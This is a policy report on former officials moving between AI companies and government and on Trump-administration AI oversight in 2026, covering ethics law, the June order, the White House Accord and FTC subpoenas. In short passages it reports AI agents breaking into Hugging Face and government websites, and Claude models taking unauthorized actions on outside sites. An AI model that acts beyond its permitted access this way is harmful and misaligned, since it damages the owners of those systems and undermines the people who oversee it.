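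Ann O'Leary became OpenAI's vice president of global policy in January 2026. She had been chief of staff to Governor Newsom and a leading adviser to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). She came from Jenner & Block, a law firm that already had OpenAI as a client, according to the firm's announcement, *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI*.

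In June OpenAI hired Dean Ball, the advocate of private certification for AI developers, who had been a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) reports that he would lead a new team studying frontier risks, effects on jobs, and the relationship between labs, governments and society. He answers to the chief strategy officer and keeps a post at a think tank. In November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Trump's Army secretary earlier in the year, to advise it on national security.

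OpenAI hired three more people in September to work in the states, Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*. Jessica Schumer, who oversees policy and partnerships across the Northeast, was chief of staff of Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and then ran Amazon's public policy work in New York. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who has the same job in the Southeast, came from Meta and had earlier worked for Jon Burns, the Republican speaker of Georgia's House. Thomas MacLellan, who handles state policy on cyber defense, has worked in cybersecurity and public policy for more than 20 years, including at Palo Alto Networks, Symantec and the National Governors Association.

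OpenAI has Democrats for New York and California, a Republican for the Southeast, and two former Trump officials. Like Leading the Future's super PACs, this gives the company allies in office whichever party wins. It has also hired corporate lobbyists from Meta, TikTok and Google, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026).

State lobbying is cheap compared with federal lobbying. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, found that OpenAI reported just over $300,000 of lobbying in California for the 2025–2026 session and nearly $140,000 in New York for 2025. OpenAI reported $3.7 million of federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

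### The senator's daughter

Jessica Schumer is the daughter of Chuck Schumer, who is due to become Senate majority leader in January. OpenAI told the New York Post that she would work on state and local matters, "not federal policy or engagement with Congress", and would take no part in advocacy to her father or his office on OpenAI business. Common Dreams' *What OpenAI Having Chuck Schumer's Daughter as a Lobbyist Tells Us* quotes the statement and calls it only superficially reassuring.

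The promise covers the most obvious problem, a daughter asking her father for a favor on behalf of her employer. But the senator knows who employs her even if she never mentions it, and OpenAI's other lobbyists can still approach his office. She also works in the state where he has held elected office for about half a century, so a New York legislator who wants to stay on good terms with him has a reason to take her call. Common Dreams makes this last point, which is the most convincing part of the criticism because it doesn't require anyone to break a promise.

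The article also accuses the senator of killing the bill that large technology companies feared most while his daughter Jessica worked for Amazon and her sister Alison for Meta. This is probably the 2022 antitrust bill on the largest online platforms, which he never brought to a vote. He said at the time that it lacked the 60 votes it needed. Nobody can be sure of that without a vote, and his daughters' jobs are only one of several possible reasons he didn't hold one.

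She is also well qualified, having done much the same job for Amazon. OpenAI might well have hired her with a different surname, though hers may have helped. Activists who want new Democratic leaders quickly took up the case, including the Revolving Door Project in *Schumer's Daughter Imperils Potential Landslide* (2026).

### Counting Biden's officials

The best-known count of officials moving to AI companies is the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which listed 98 senior Biden administration officials who had done so by August 3. Nine days later, the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at over 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir.

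The group searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. It judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked career histories against professional biographies and government records.

They defined an AI company as one whose business depends significantly on AI, which excludes companies that merely use it. The definition covers frontier developers, chip makers, defense contractors, industry lobbying groups, consultants with AI clients, and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI start-ups. Only about half the people on the list work for the four companies named above.

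The group gives no baseline for its count, such as how many officials went to banks or law firms, or how many from earlier administrations joined technology companies. The 98 people on its list are a small share of those who could have moved, because a president fills roughly 4,000 political posts and the list also includes some career officials. The group counts people by employer rather than by duties, so someone who manages a child safety project at Meta counts the same as a lobbyist.

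The list covers only Democrats because the group wants to keep these people out of senior jobs in the next Democratic administration, so it can't show which party is closer to the industry. It also omits some of the most prominent Democrats, including Lehane, O'Leary and Jessica Schumer, who made their names working for Clinton, Newsom and Obama, not Biden.

The Revolving Door Project acknowledges that some career officials may have lost their jobs in the Trump administration's civil service cuts, but argues that people with their credentials could find work outside AI and government relations. That argument is reasonable for a former deputy assistant secretary, but weaker for a specialist in chips or cybersecurity, whose skills are worth more to the companies on the list than to other employers.

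Several of the former officials AI companies have hired know about national security or industrial policy. OpenAI hired Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz from the office that subsidized American chip factories, and Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker, who had both worked at the Defense Department. Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force, now leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. These companies want government contracts as well as favorable laws, and they may have made some of these hires mainly to win contracts.

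### Anthropic and the Trump administration

Anthropic hired several former Biden officials in early 2025, which annoyed Trump officials working on AI, according to Varnham O'Regan in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. That June, it nearly chose a Republican for its top government relations job but instead promoted Sarah Heck internally.

In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, pointed to his record in technology, public service and governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Liddell had also been a senior executive at Microsoft and General Motors, and would have been a plausible director of any large company. But Anthropic had been quarreling publicly with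 the White House since October, and a director with his contacts was an obvious asset.

Hiring former officials did not protect Anthropic much. In March the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk because it would not allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, as The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* recounts. In April The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump’s MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* suggested that the hiring of Harrison Fields, a former Trump aide, might explain a thaw in relations, but it offered little evidence beyond the timing. In June the administration used export rules to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. The former officials' contacts may have softened these disputes in unreported ways, but did not prevent them.

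### Moving into government

People with ties to AI companies also take government jobs, and the best-documented example comes from the Biden years. Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and held senior White House posts in 2021 and 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show how he brought in Ben Buchanan, a CSET colleague, through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow experts from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

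The alleged conflict of interest concerns CSET's funding. Almost all of it came from Open Philanthropy, which gave the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main donor was Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million. In government, Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such limits. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that large AI companies were using such arrangements to influence Biden's AI policy "from the inside."

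Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The dates support him, since CSET researchers were recommending tighter chip controls in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and the company had no product on sale when the main controls took effect in October 2022. More likely, a foundation funded scholars who already held that view, and the government then hired them. That would still give a wealthy donor influence, but it would not amount to a company dictating policy.

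The Trump administration reversed a similar appointment in April 2026. The Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, the center that tests frontier models, then replaced him during onboarding with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports only that the department had decided to go in another direction. Burns would have had a conflict of interest, since he would have been testing his former employers' models. But most people who know these models well have worked for the companies that make them, so a testing center that excluded them would struggle to do its job.

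Investors who enter government while keeping ties to the industry raise a sharper version of the same problem.

### What the law restricts

Federal law restricts whom former officials may contact, but none of the seven restrictions in the main statute, *18 U.S.C. § 207*, stops anyone from accepting a job, according to the federal ethics office's summary. OpenJurist's *18 USC 207* reproduces the statute's text.

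| Former position | What the person may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Any executive branch employee | Try to influence the government on a specific contract, case or similar matter they worked on personally | Permanently |
| Any executive branch employee | The same, for specific matters under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Senior official | Ask their old department for official action on anyone else's behalf | One year |
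| Cabinet secretary or similar | The same, and also for top officials across the executive branch | Two years |
| Senator | Lobby Congress | Two years |
| House member | Lobby Congress | One year |
| Senior congressional staff | Lobby their old office, committee or, for Senate staff, the whole Senate | One year |

The permanent ban covers only matters that involve particular parties, such as a contract with one company, and not general legislation or broad policy. It therefore doesn't stop someone who wrote a national AI plan from lobbying on it for the rest of their career. Ball left the White House in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*, so any one-year limit on him would have had only weeks left when he started at OpenAI.

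Most behind-the-scenes advice is legal too. Apart from special rules for procurement officials and bank examiners, federal post-employment laws mainly restrict lobbying and advocacy directed at current federal officials (Maskell 2014, *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel*).

Presidents have added stricter rules through ethics pledges, but the pledges rarely last. Biden's appointees promised not to lobby their old agencies for two years, and senior ones also promised not to help others do so behind the scenes for a year. Those limits stopped binding them when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Ethics Changes for Trump Administration Appointees*. Fox News (2021) reported that Trump had released his own first-term appointees from a lobbying ban hours before leaving office in 2021, and that Clinton had done much the same. Officials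 who expect their own president or the next one to cancel the pledge have little reason to plan around it.

These restrictions mostly do not apply to OpenAI's state team. The federal statute restricts contact with federal officials, and Jessica Schumer's federal job ended about ten years ago. States have their own cooling-off laws, as MultiState explains, but those generally apply to people who worked for that state.

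Section 207 covers former officials but not their families. Since 2007, Senate rules have required senators to keep their staff from official contact with the senators' close relatives who are registered lobbyists. Someone who lobbies only in Albany doesn't have to register in Washington, so OpenAI's promise goes somewhat further than the rule, but no official enforces the promise.

### What the companies gain

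A former official might bring a company access to old colleagues, knowledge of how government works, or expertise in a subject. Officials still in government might also favor a company because they hope to work there. Laws can improve when companies pay for expertise, but paying for access gives richer companies more opportunity to make their case to officials.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) provides the best evidence on access. It followed former congressional staff who had become lobbyists. When the senator a lobbyist had once worked for left the Senate, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24% on average. The fall was immediate and lasting, even when the senator left unexpectedly. The lobbyists still knew as much about Senate procedure and their subjects, so clients must have been paying for the connection. The lobbyists also kept most of their income,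 which suggests that other skills or contacts mattered too.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi's *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014) compared the value of lobbyists' connections with that of their expertise. It used campaign donations to identify which politicians each lobbyist was close to. When one of those politicians moved to a different committee, the lobbyists tended to start working on the new committee's issues, which subject experts would be unlikely to do. The study also found some specialists whom politicians of both parties would listen to, but connections raised lobbyists' pay more consistently than expertise did.

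In *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections*, McCrain (2018) found that former staff earned more as lobbyists when they knew more people who still worked in Congress. Most of the political appointees whom the 98 Biden officials worked with left government in January 2025, so the officials' contacts are of little use in Trump's agencies today. The companies that hired them are probably paying for expertise, help with government contracts, or contacts that would become useful if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028. O'Leary's contacts in Sacramento and Harvill-Childs's in Atlanta are more useful now.

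The hope of a future job is harder to study, because officials seldom admit to it. *Exit Strategy* (Shepherd and You, 2020) examined congressional staff who later became lobbyists. In those staffers' last term, the members employing them gave lobbying firms more access and sponsored more bills on subjects that interest lobbyists' clients. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

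But the prospect of a private job can also make officials stricter. deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending the agency's targets had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill. The effect at CAISI would depend on whether AI companies prefer to hire testers who found real flaws in their models or testers who were easy to deal with.

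Federal employees must step back from decisions about a company once they start negotiating a job with it, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*. The rule doesn't cover someone who merely hopes for an offer. Such cases are hard to judge, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's career shows. As head of the Carnegie Endowment, he co-led the working group behind California's SB 53. In January 2026, about seven months after the group reported, he joined the independent trust that oversees Anthropic's mission, and he has since become the company's global affairs chief. Nothing suggests that he had either position in mind when he advised Governor Newsom, and Anthropic had good reason to want a former California Supreme Court justice.

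Much of this research is about Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* also points out, but most of the officials whom AI companies have hired came from the executive branch. The studies of lobbyists also measure what clients pay, not what they get, and a company could overpay for contacts that never change a law.

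### The case for hiring them

Frontier developers now have to follow safety laws in several states, negotiate testing agreements with CAISI, and sell to agencies with complicated purchasing rules. They need employees who understand government, and most people who understand it have worked there. Bertrand and colleagues' evidence on bipartisan experts suggests that legislators also find some of these people useful. A rule strict enough to keep former officials out of the industry would also discourage AI specialists from taking government jobs.

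Former officials may also bring the government's concerns into the company. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had led safety work at the federal institute that became CAISI, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). He is one of the best-known AI safety researchers, and he could make OpenAI more careful. Ball told Axios that he wanted to shape a "still-nascent institution" (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

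Ball's hire doesn't look like a reward for changing his mind, since he had proposed private governance of AI developers before he joined the White House. After he left, he described himself to 80,000 Hours as "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist", though he added that AI companies were responsible for mitigating some well-known potential harms. But the job gives him a larger budget and a better platform for promoting his views. People who think frontier developers need much stricter rules are less likely to get such an offer or accept it.

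### Has a hire changed a policy?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly traced a change in AI policy to the hiring of a particular former official. Lehane came closest to making such a claim in an interview posted by Encode AI. He said that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors, who worried that their states would lose part of the AI boom if the laws were too strict. Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor's AI decisions "are not engineered by any one stakeholder". Lehane benefits from looking effective and Newsom from looking independent, so neither statement is strong evidence.

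Both hires came after the governors had settled their states' AI laws, so neither woman could have influenced those laws from her new job. Newsom signed SB 53 more than three months before O'Leary, his former chief of staff, joined OpenAI. She may have advised the company earlier at her law firm, but the firm's announcement doesn't mention this. Hochul had finished rewriting the RAISE Act by March 2026, when Jessica Schumer still worked for Amazon.

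If Schumer has any influence, it will come later, most likely on the rules that New York's new oversight office writes. Comparing OpenAI's comments on those rules with the earlier and final drafts would show which of its requests the office accepted. Meeting records, which New Yorkers can request under the state's freedom of information law, would help separate her influence from that of OpenAI's other lobbyists.

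## Technology investors and AI oversight in the Trump White House

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan moved from venture capital into government. Sacks, who co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures, became Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, an informal title for an adviser who coordinates policy across agencies. Krishnan, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior White House adviser on AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes the two as key architects of the administration's AI agenda.

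### A part-time official with investments

Sacks was a special government employee, a status for outside experts who advise the government temporarily. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) explained in a letter about him that these employees may work at most 130 days in any 365, counting every day on which they do more than trivial work. Their ethics rules are looser because their service is short. Unlike regular officials, they may take pay from a private company for time spent on government work. Sacks took no government salary.

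Trump chose Sacks in December 2024, and Sacks left the post in March 2026. The Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) notes that this was well over 130 days after his appointment. But the 130-day limit counts days worked, and Mitchell's *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) reports that his were not consecutive. Only a log of those days would show whether he stayed within the limit.

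A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances or those of their family or business partners. An agency can waive the ban if it considers the official's stake too small to matter. In March 2025 the White House gave Sacks two waivers, one for crypto and one for AI. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the waivers described him as having sold or being in the process of selling most of his assets in both fields, and the rest as "not so substantial" as to influence his work.

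Weiss (2025) reported in Fortune that Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was Sacks's own. But the Times found that Sacks had hundreds of technology investments. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* lists Craft's stakes in Anduril, a defense contractor, and Replit, an AI coding start-up.

The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar* quotes the crypto waiver as covering "particular matters of general applicability", meaning rules for a whole industry rather than a case about one company. That is a wide exemption for an investor, because such a rule can affect every stake he has in that industry. The statute does not cover very broad policy, so Sacks may not have needed a waiver to help write a national AI plan.

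The White House was also judging its own adviser. It had to consult the Office of Government Ethics, but the memo said the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", according to a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published. Trump had fired the ethics office's director a month earlier.

Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz who now runs the federal personnel office, defends bringing people like Sacks into government. In *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026), he said he would not dismiss the risk of conflicts, but that it was worth taking "some modicum of risk" to get people with different experience. He promised not to let recruits from the private sector decide what the government buys. That rule is sensible for engineers on two-year postings, but it does not address an adviser who shapes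 policy for the industry he invests in.

Sacks might well have given the same advice if he had owned no shares, since it matched what many technology investors already believed. In that case, the industry influenced policy mainly by helping to choose the advisers. Marc Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending "half" his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, helping to pick staff, and his former partner Krishnan got one of the jobs.

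### The argument for light regulation

Sacks co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and oversaw its March 2026 framework, which asked Congress to override state AI laws. Krishnan worked with him to promote that idea on Capitol Hill.

Their case begins with competition between countries. In January 2026, Trump's Council of Economic Advisers compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and argued that it could cause a "Great Divergence" in growth between nations (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026, *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence*). If so, delaying every new model by a few months would hurt the United States, because China would keep developing its own.

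They also argue that it is too early for rules, because officials do not yet know which dangers are real and could easily regulate the wrong ones, and rules are hard to repeal. The Action Plan warned that regulating now would "smother" American innovation. Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris in February 2025, according to The Business Times' *Which AI camp has Trump's ear now?*

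Rules also favor companies that can afford lawyers, which is why Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking an advantage through regulation. Harmful acts such as breaking into a bank are already illegal, whether or not someone uses a model to commit them.

People with no financial stake in AI also hold these views. The point about existing law is the weakest, because criminal law punishes hackers but does not cover a model that breaks into a system without being asked to, which happened several times in 2026. The point about timing is stronger, but it supports waiting only until there is evidence of serious danger, which the administration decided it had in April 2026.

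### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what it could do to the financial system. According to Axios, he persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who did not usually work on AI policy. By early May the New York Times was reporting that the White House might create "a formal government review process" for models before release.

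The Week's *AI* quotes Tina Nguyen of The Verge, who said the administration had "pulled a 180". She gave three reasons: Mythos had frightened security officials, other countries were writing their own rules, and the White House had pushed Sacks out. Mitchell reports instead that Sacks left because he had reached his 130-day limit. He left before Anthropic announced Mythos, so alarm over the model cannot explain his exit. His exit did mean that the official most likely to argue against a review was no longer at the White House every day.

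Some people who had favored light rules were changing their minds too. That spring, Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan, joined Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, in calling for mandatory audits of developers' safety claims. Independent expert bodies would do the audits under government oversight.

Trump planned to sign an order on May 21, and the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing. He postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. The postponement reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The Revolving Door Project names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the callers.

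Trump signed a revised order on June 2, and accounts differ on how much the calls had changed it. The Revolving Door Project calls the new text "gutted", while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical. The most detailed comparison, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR, mostly supports Lennett but identifies two notable differences. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, and the signed order cut that to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

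BGR does not list a switch from mandatory to voluntary review, so the draft review was probably voluntary too. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* attributes the delay to concern that a 90-day wait would help Chinese competitors, and the callers may have told Trump the same thing. The calls are still the clearest known case of personal access changing federal AI policy, because Trump was about to sign one text and signed a weaker one after them. But the change only shortened a voluntary review by 60 days.

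The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how the review works. Agencies build a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access, and help choose the trusted partners who receive it next, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The test measures only hacking ability, so a model would not qualify on the ground that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

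Officials finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing that month. Companies not invited to the briefing might have to decide whether to join the program without seeing its details. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller labs complained. The secrecy gave large developers an advantage over small ones, as Sacks had said regulation would.

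The relevant clause says only that this part of the order does not authorize licensing, preclearance or permits. It does not bar the government from requiring licenses, contrary to SOFX's account. Officials kept whatever powers they had under other laws, and within two weeks they used one against Anthropic.

### The conflict with Anthropic

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor when the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March over its limits on military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that no organization doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even outside defense contracts, and Anthropic went to court. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* argues that Hegseth had no authority to impose that restriction. It also notes that no other AI company had faced an equivalent sanction, not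 even DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that several federal agencies have banned.

The Pentagon had a reasonable complaint, since a military cannot easily rely on a supplier that decides which missions its product may serve. But it could have ended the contract and bought from another company. OpenAI stepped in as a replacement, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The extra penalty hurt Anthropic without giving the military anything it could not get elsewhere.

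In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but he was out after four days. The department gave no specific reason, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that he was removed after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

Burns had a potential conflict of interest, but the White House could have offered Burns the same asset sales and waivers it had used to deal with Sacks's conflicts. If the Post is right, the White House disqualified Burns over a past job at Anthropic, even though it had let Sacks serve with current technology investments.

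Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, took over as acting director. CAISI, the federal body with the most experience testing frontier models, changed leaders repeatedly while the government was working out how to review them.

The largest clash came in June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, and the company took down Mythos and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that it had just released to the public. Export rules let the department require a license before a company supplies a product to foreigners. A developer that sells online worldwide cannot easily separate foreign customers from Americans, which probably explains why Anthropic withdrew the models completely. Axios said the letter effectively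 created a licensing regime that could eventually reach other developers. The withdrawal was temporary, and by December Anthropic was selling a later version, Fable 5.2.

The officials involved had safety concerns. Amazon took its worries about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, and Anthropic sent senior safety staff to meet the Commerce Department. But Axios also blamed personality clashes in a separate story, which the programmer Willison (2026) called the best collection of "behind-the-scenes gossip" on the dispute. The story's anonymous sources on both sides had reasons to blame each other. Nobody has published a standard that Fable failed and rival models passed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision was about safety.

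### The White House Accord

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says OpenAI's agents were responsible and had also hacked government websites. AI executives began asking for government rules. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump called warnings about AI a "HOAX" in September. But on September 29, he brought technology leaders to the White House to sign a one-page agreement.

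Six people signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whose donations helped fund Leading the Future. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

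The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the work and receives both sets of reports.

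Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The board committee is supposed to make the company fix problems, so the company's own directors have the final authority. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

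The Accord resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023, though its promises about audits and boards are more specific. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Accord says that turning its measures into law might make sense "over time". Illinois had already made audits mandatory, and the FRONTIER Act proposed to do so nationally.

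The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

The commitments at first had no dates, but on December 3 the administration and the six companies agreed on some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31 each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

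The dates make the Accord easier to check, because reporters can ask each company in January which auditors it hired. Whether the companies publish the auditors' findings will be a stronger test.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named with his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His deputies are Kupor, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

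The Force held its first meeting on October 15 and has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due around mid-February 2027. Michael leads a committee on reporting and responding to incidents, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement. Sacks will lead the risk study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. He spent a year arguing that AI's risks did not justify new rules. He also co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, where the Revolving Door Project counts 12 of 13 members as executives or venture capitalists with large AI investments.

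Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has offered financial regulation as a model. He told the Wall Street Journal that financial regulators had worked out risk models with the industry, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. But bank regulators can inspect and punish banks, and the Force has no comparable powers over AI developers. The SEC once supervised the largest investment banks under a voluntary program. It closed the program in September 2008, and its then chairman, Christopher Cox, said the financial crisis had shown that voluntary regulation does not work.

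The Force has been firmer about incidents. On October 9 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unauthorized actions on outside websites, including government ones. Officials said the same day that they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and fix such problems, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. A White House task force cannot make this a legal duty just by announcing it.

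The FTC does have legal powers. The day after the companies signed the Accord, a senior official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. On October 14 it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget reports that the agency also wants some marketing materials and plans to seek testimony from top executives.

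Ferguson is wary of new rules that could become a "moat" and prefers to enforce existing laws. The two companies must hand over documents, and the agency can seek penalties if it finds deception. But consumer protection law is poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because it punishes companies for misleading people about a model's safety, and a company could release a very dangerous model without deceiving anyone.

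The same law could make the Accord partly enforceable. If a company falsely tells the public that it is keeping its Accord promises, the FTC could treat that as deception. This would depend on Ferguson, who sits on the Force that negotiates with the companies he is investigating.

### What moved the policy

These measures fall at very different places on the ladder of constraint.

| 2026 | Measure | Who it covers | Place on the ladder |
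|---|---|---|---|
| March | Pentagon's supply-chain designation | Anthropic | Outside it, as a penalty in a dispute over military use |
| June 2 | Early government access to models | Developers that choose to join | Voluntary commitment |
| June | Commerce Department's export controls | Anthropic | Power to halt a model |
| September 29 | White House Accord | Six signatories | Voluntary commitment |
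| October 9 | Force's demand that companies report and fix incidents | AI companies | Resembles a transparency law, but with no law behind it |
| October 14 | FTC subpoenas | Anthropic and OpenAI | Legal liability, under existing law |

Security alarms best explain the timing. The June order followed Mythos by two months, and the Accord, the Force and the subpoenas followed a summer of models breaking into other people's systems. Public opinion was moving the same way, and an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. But alarm does not explain why every industry-wide measure stayed voluntary.

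Trump's own views are a better explanation for that. He revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised in July 2024, months before he appointed Sacks. He has since ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista, although some industry leaders were asking for it. Investors may have helped form his views, since Sacks had co-hosted a fundraiser for him the month before the platform came out. But Trump already mostly agreed with Sacks by the time Sacks joined the White House.

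Investors' access mattered more for the details of AI policy than for its overall direction. It probably shortened the review in the June order. But one former official's claim that Andreessen Horowitz's chief lobbyist has a veto over all AI proposals does not fit the facts. A draft with a 90-day review got as far as the planned day of signing, and less than two weeks later Trump signed an order the firm's allies had tried to stop. Sacks's departure did not produce a lasting turn toward regulation either, since the White House chose self-policing six months after he left.

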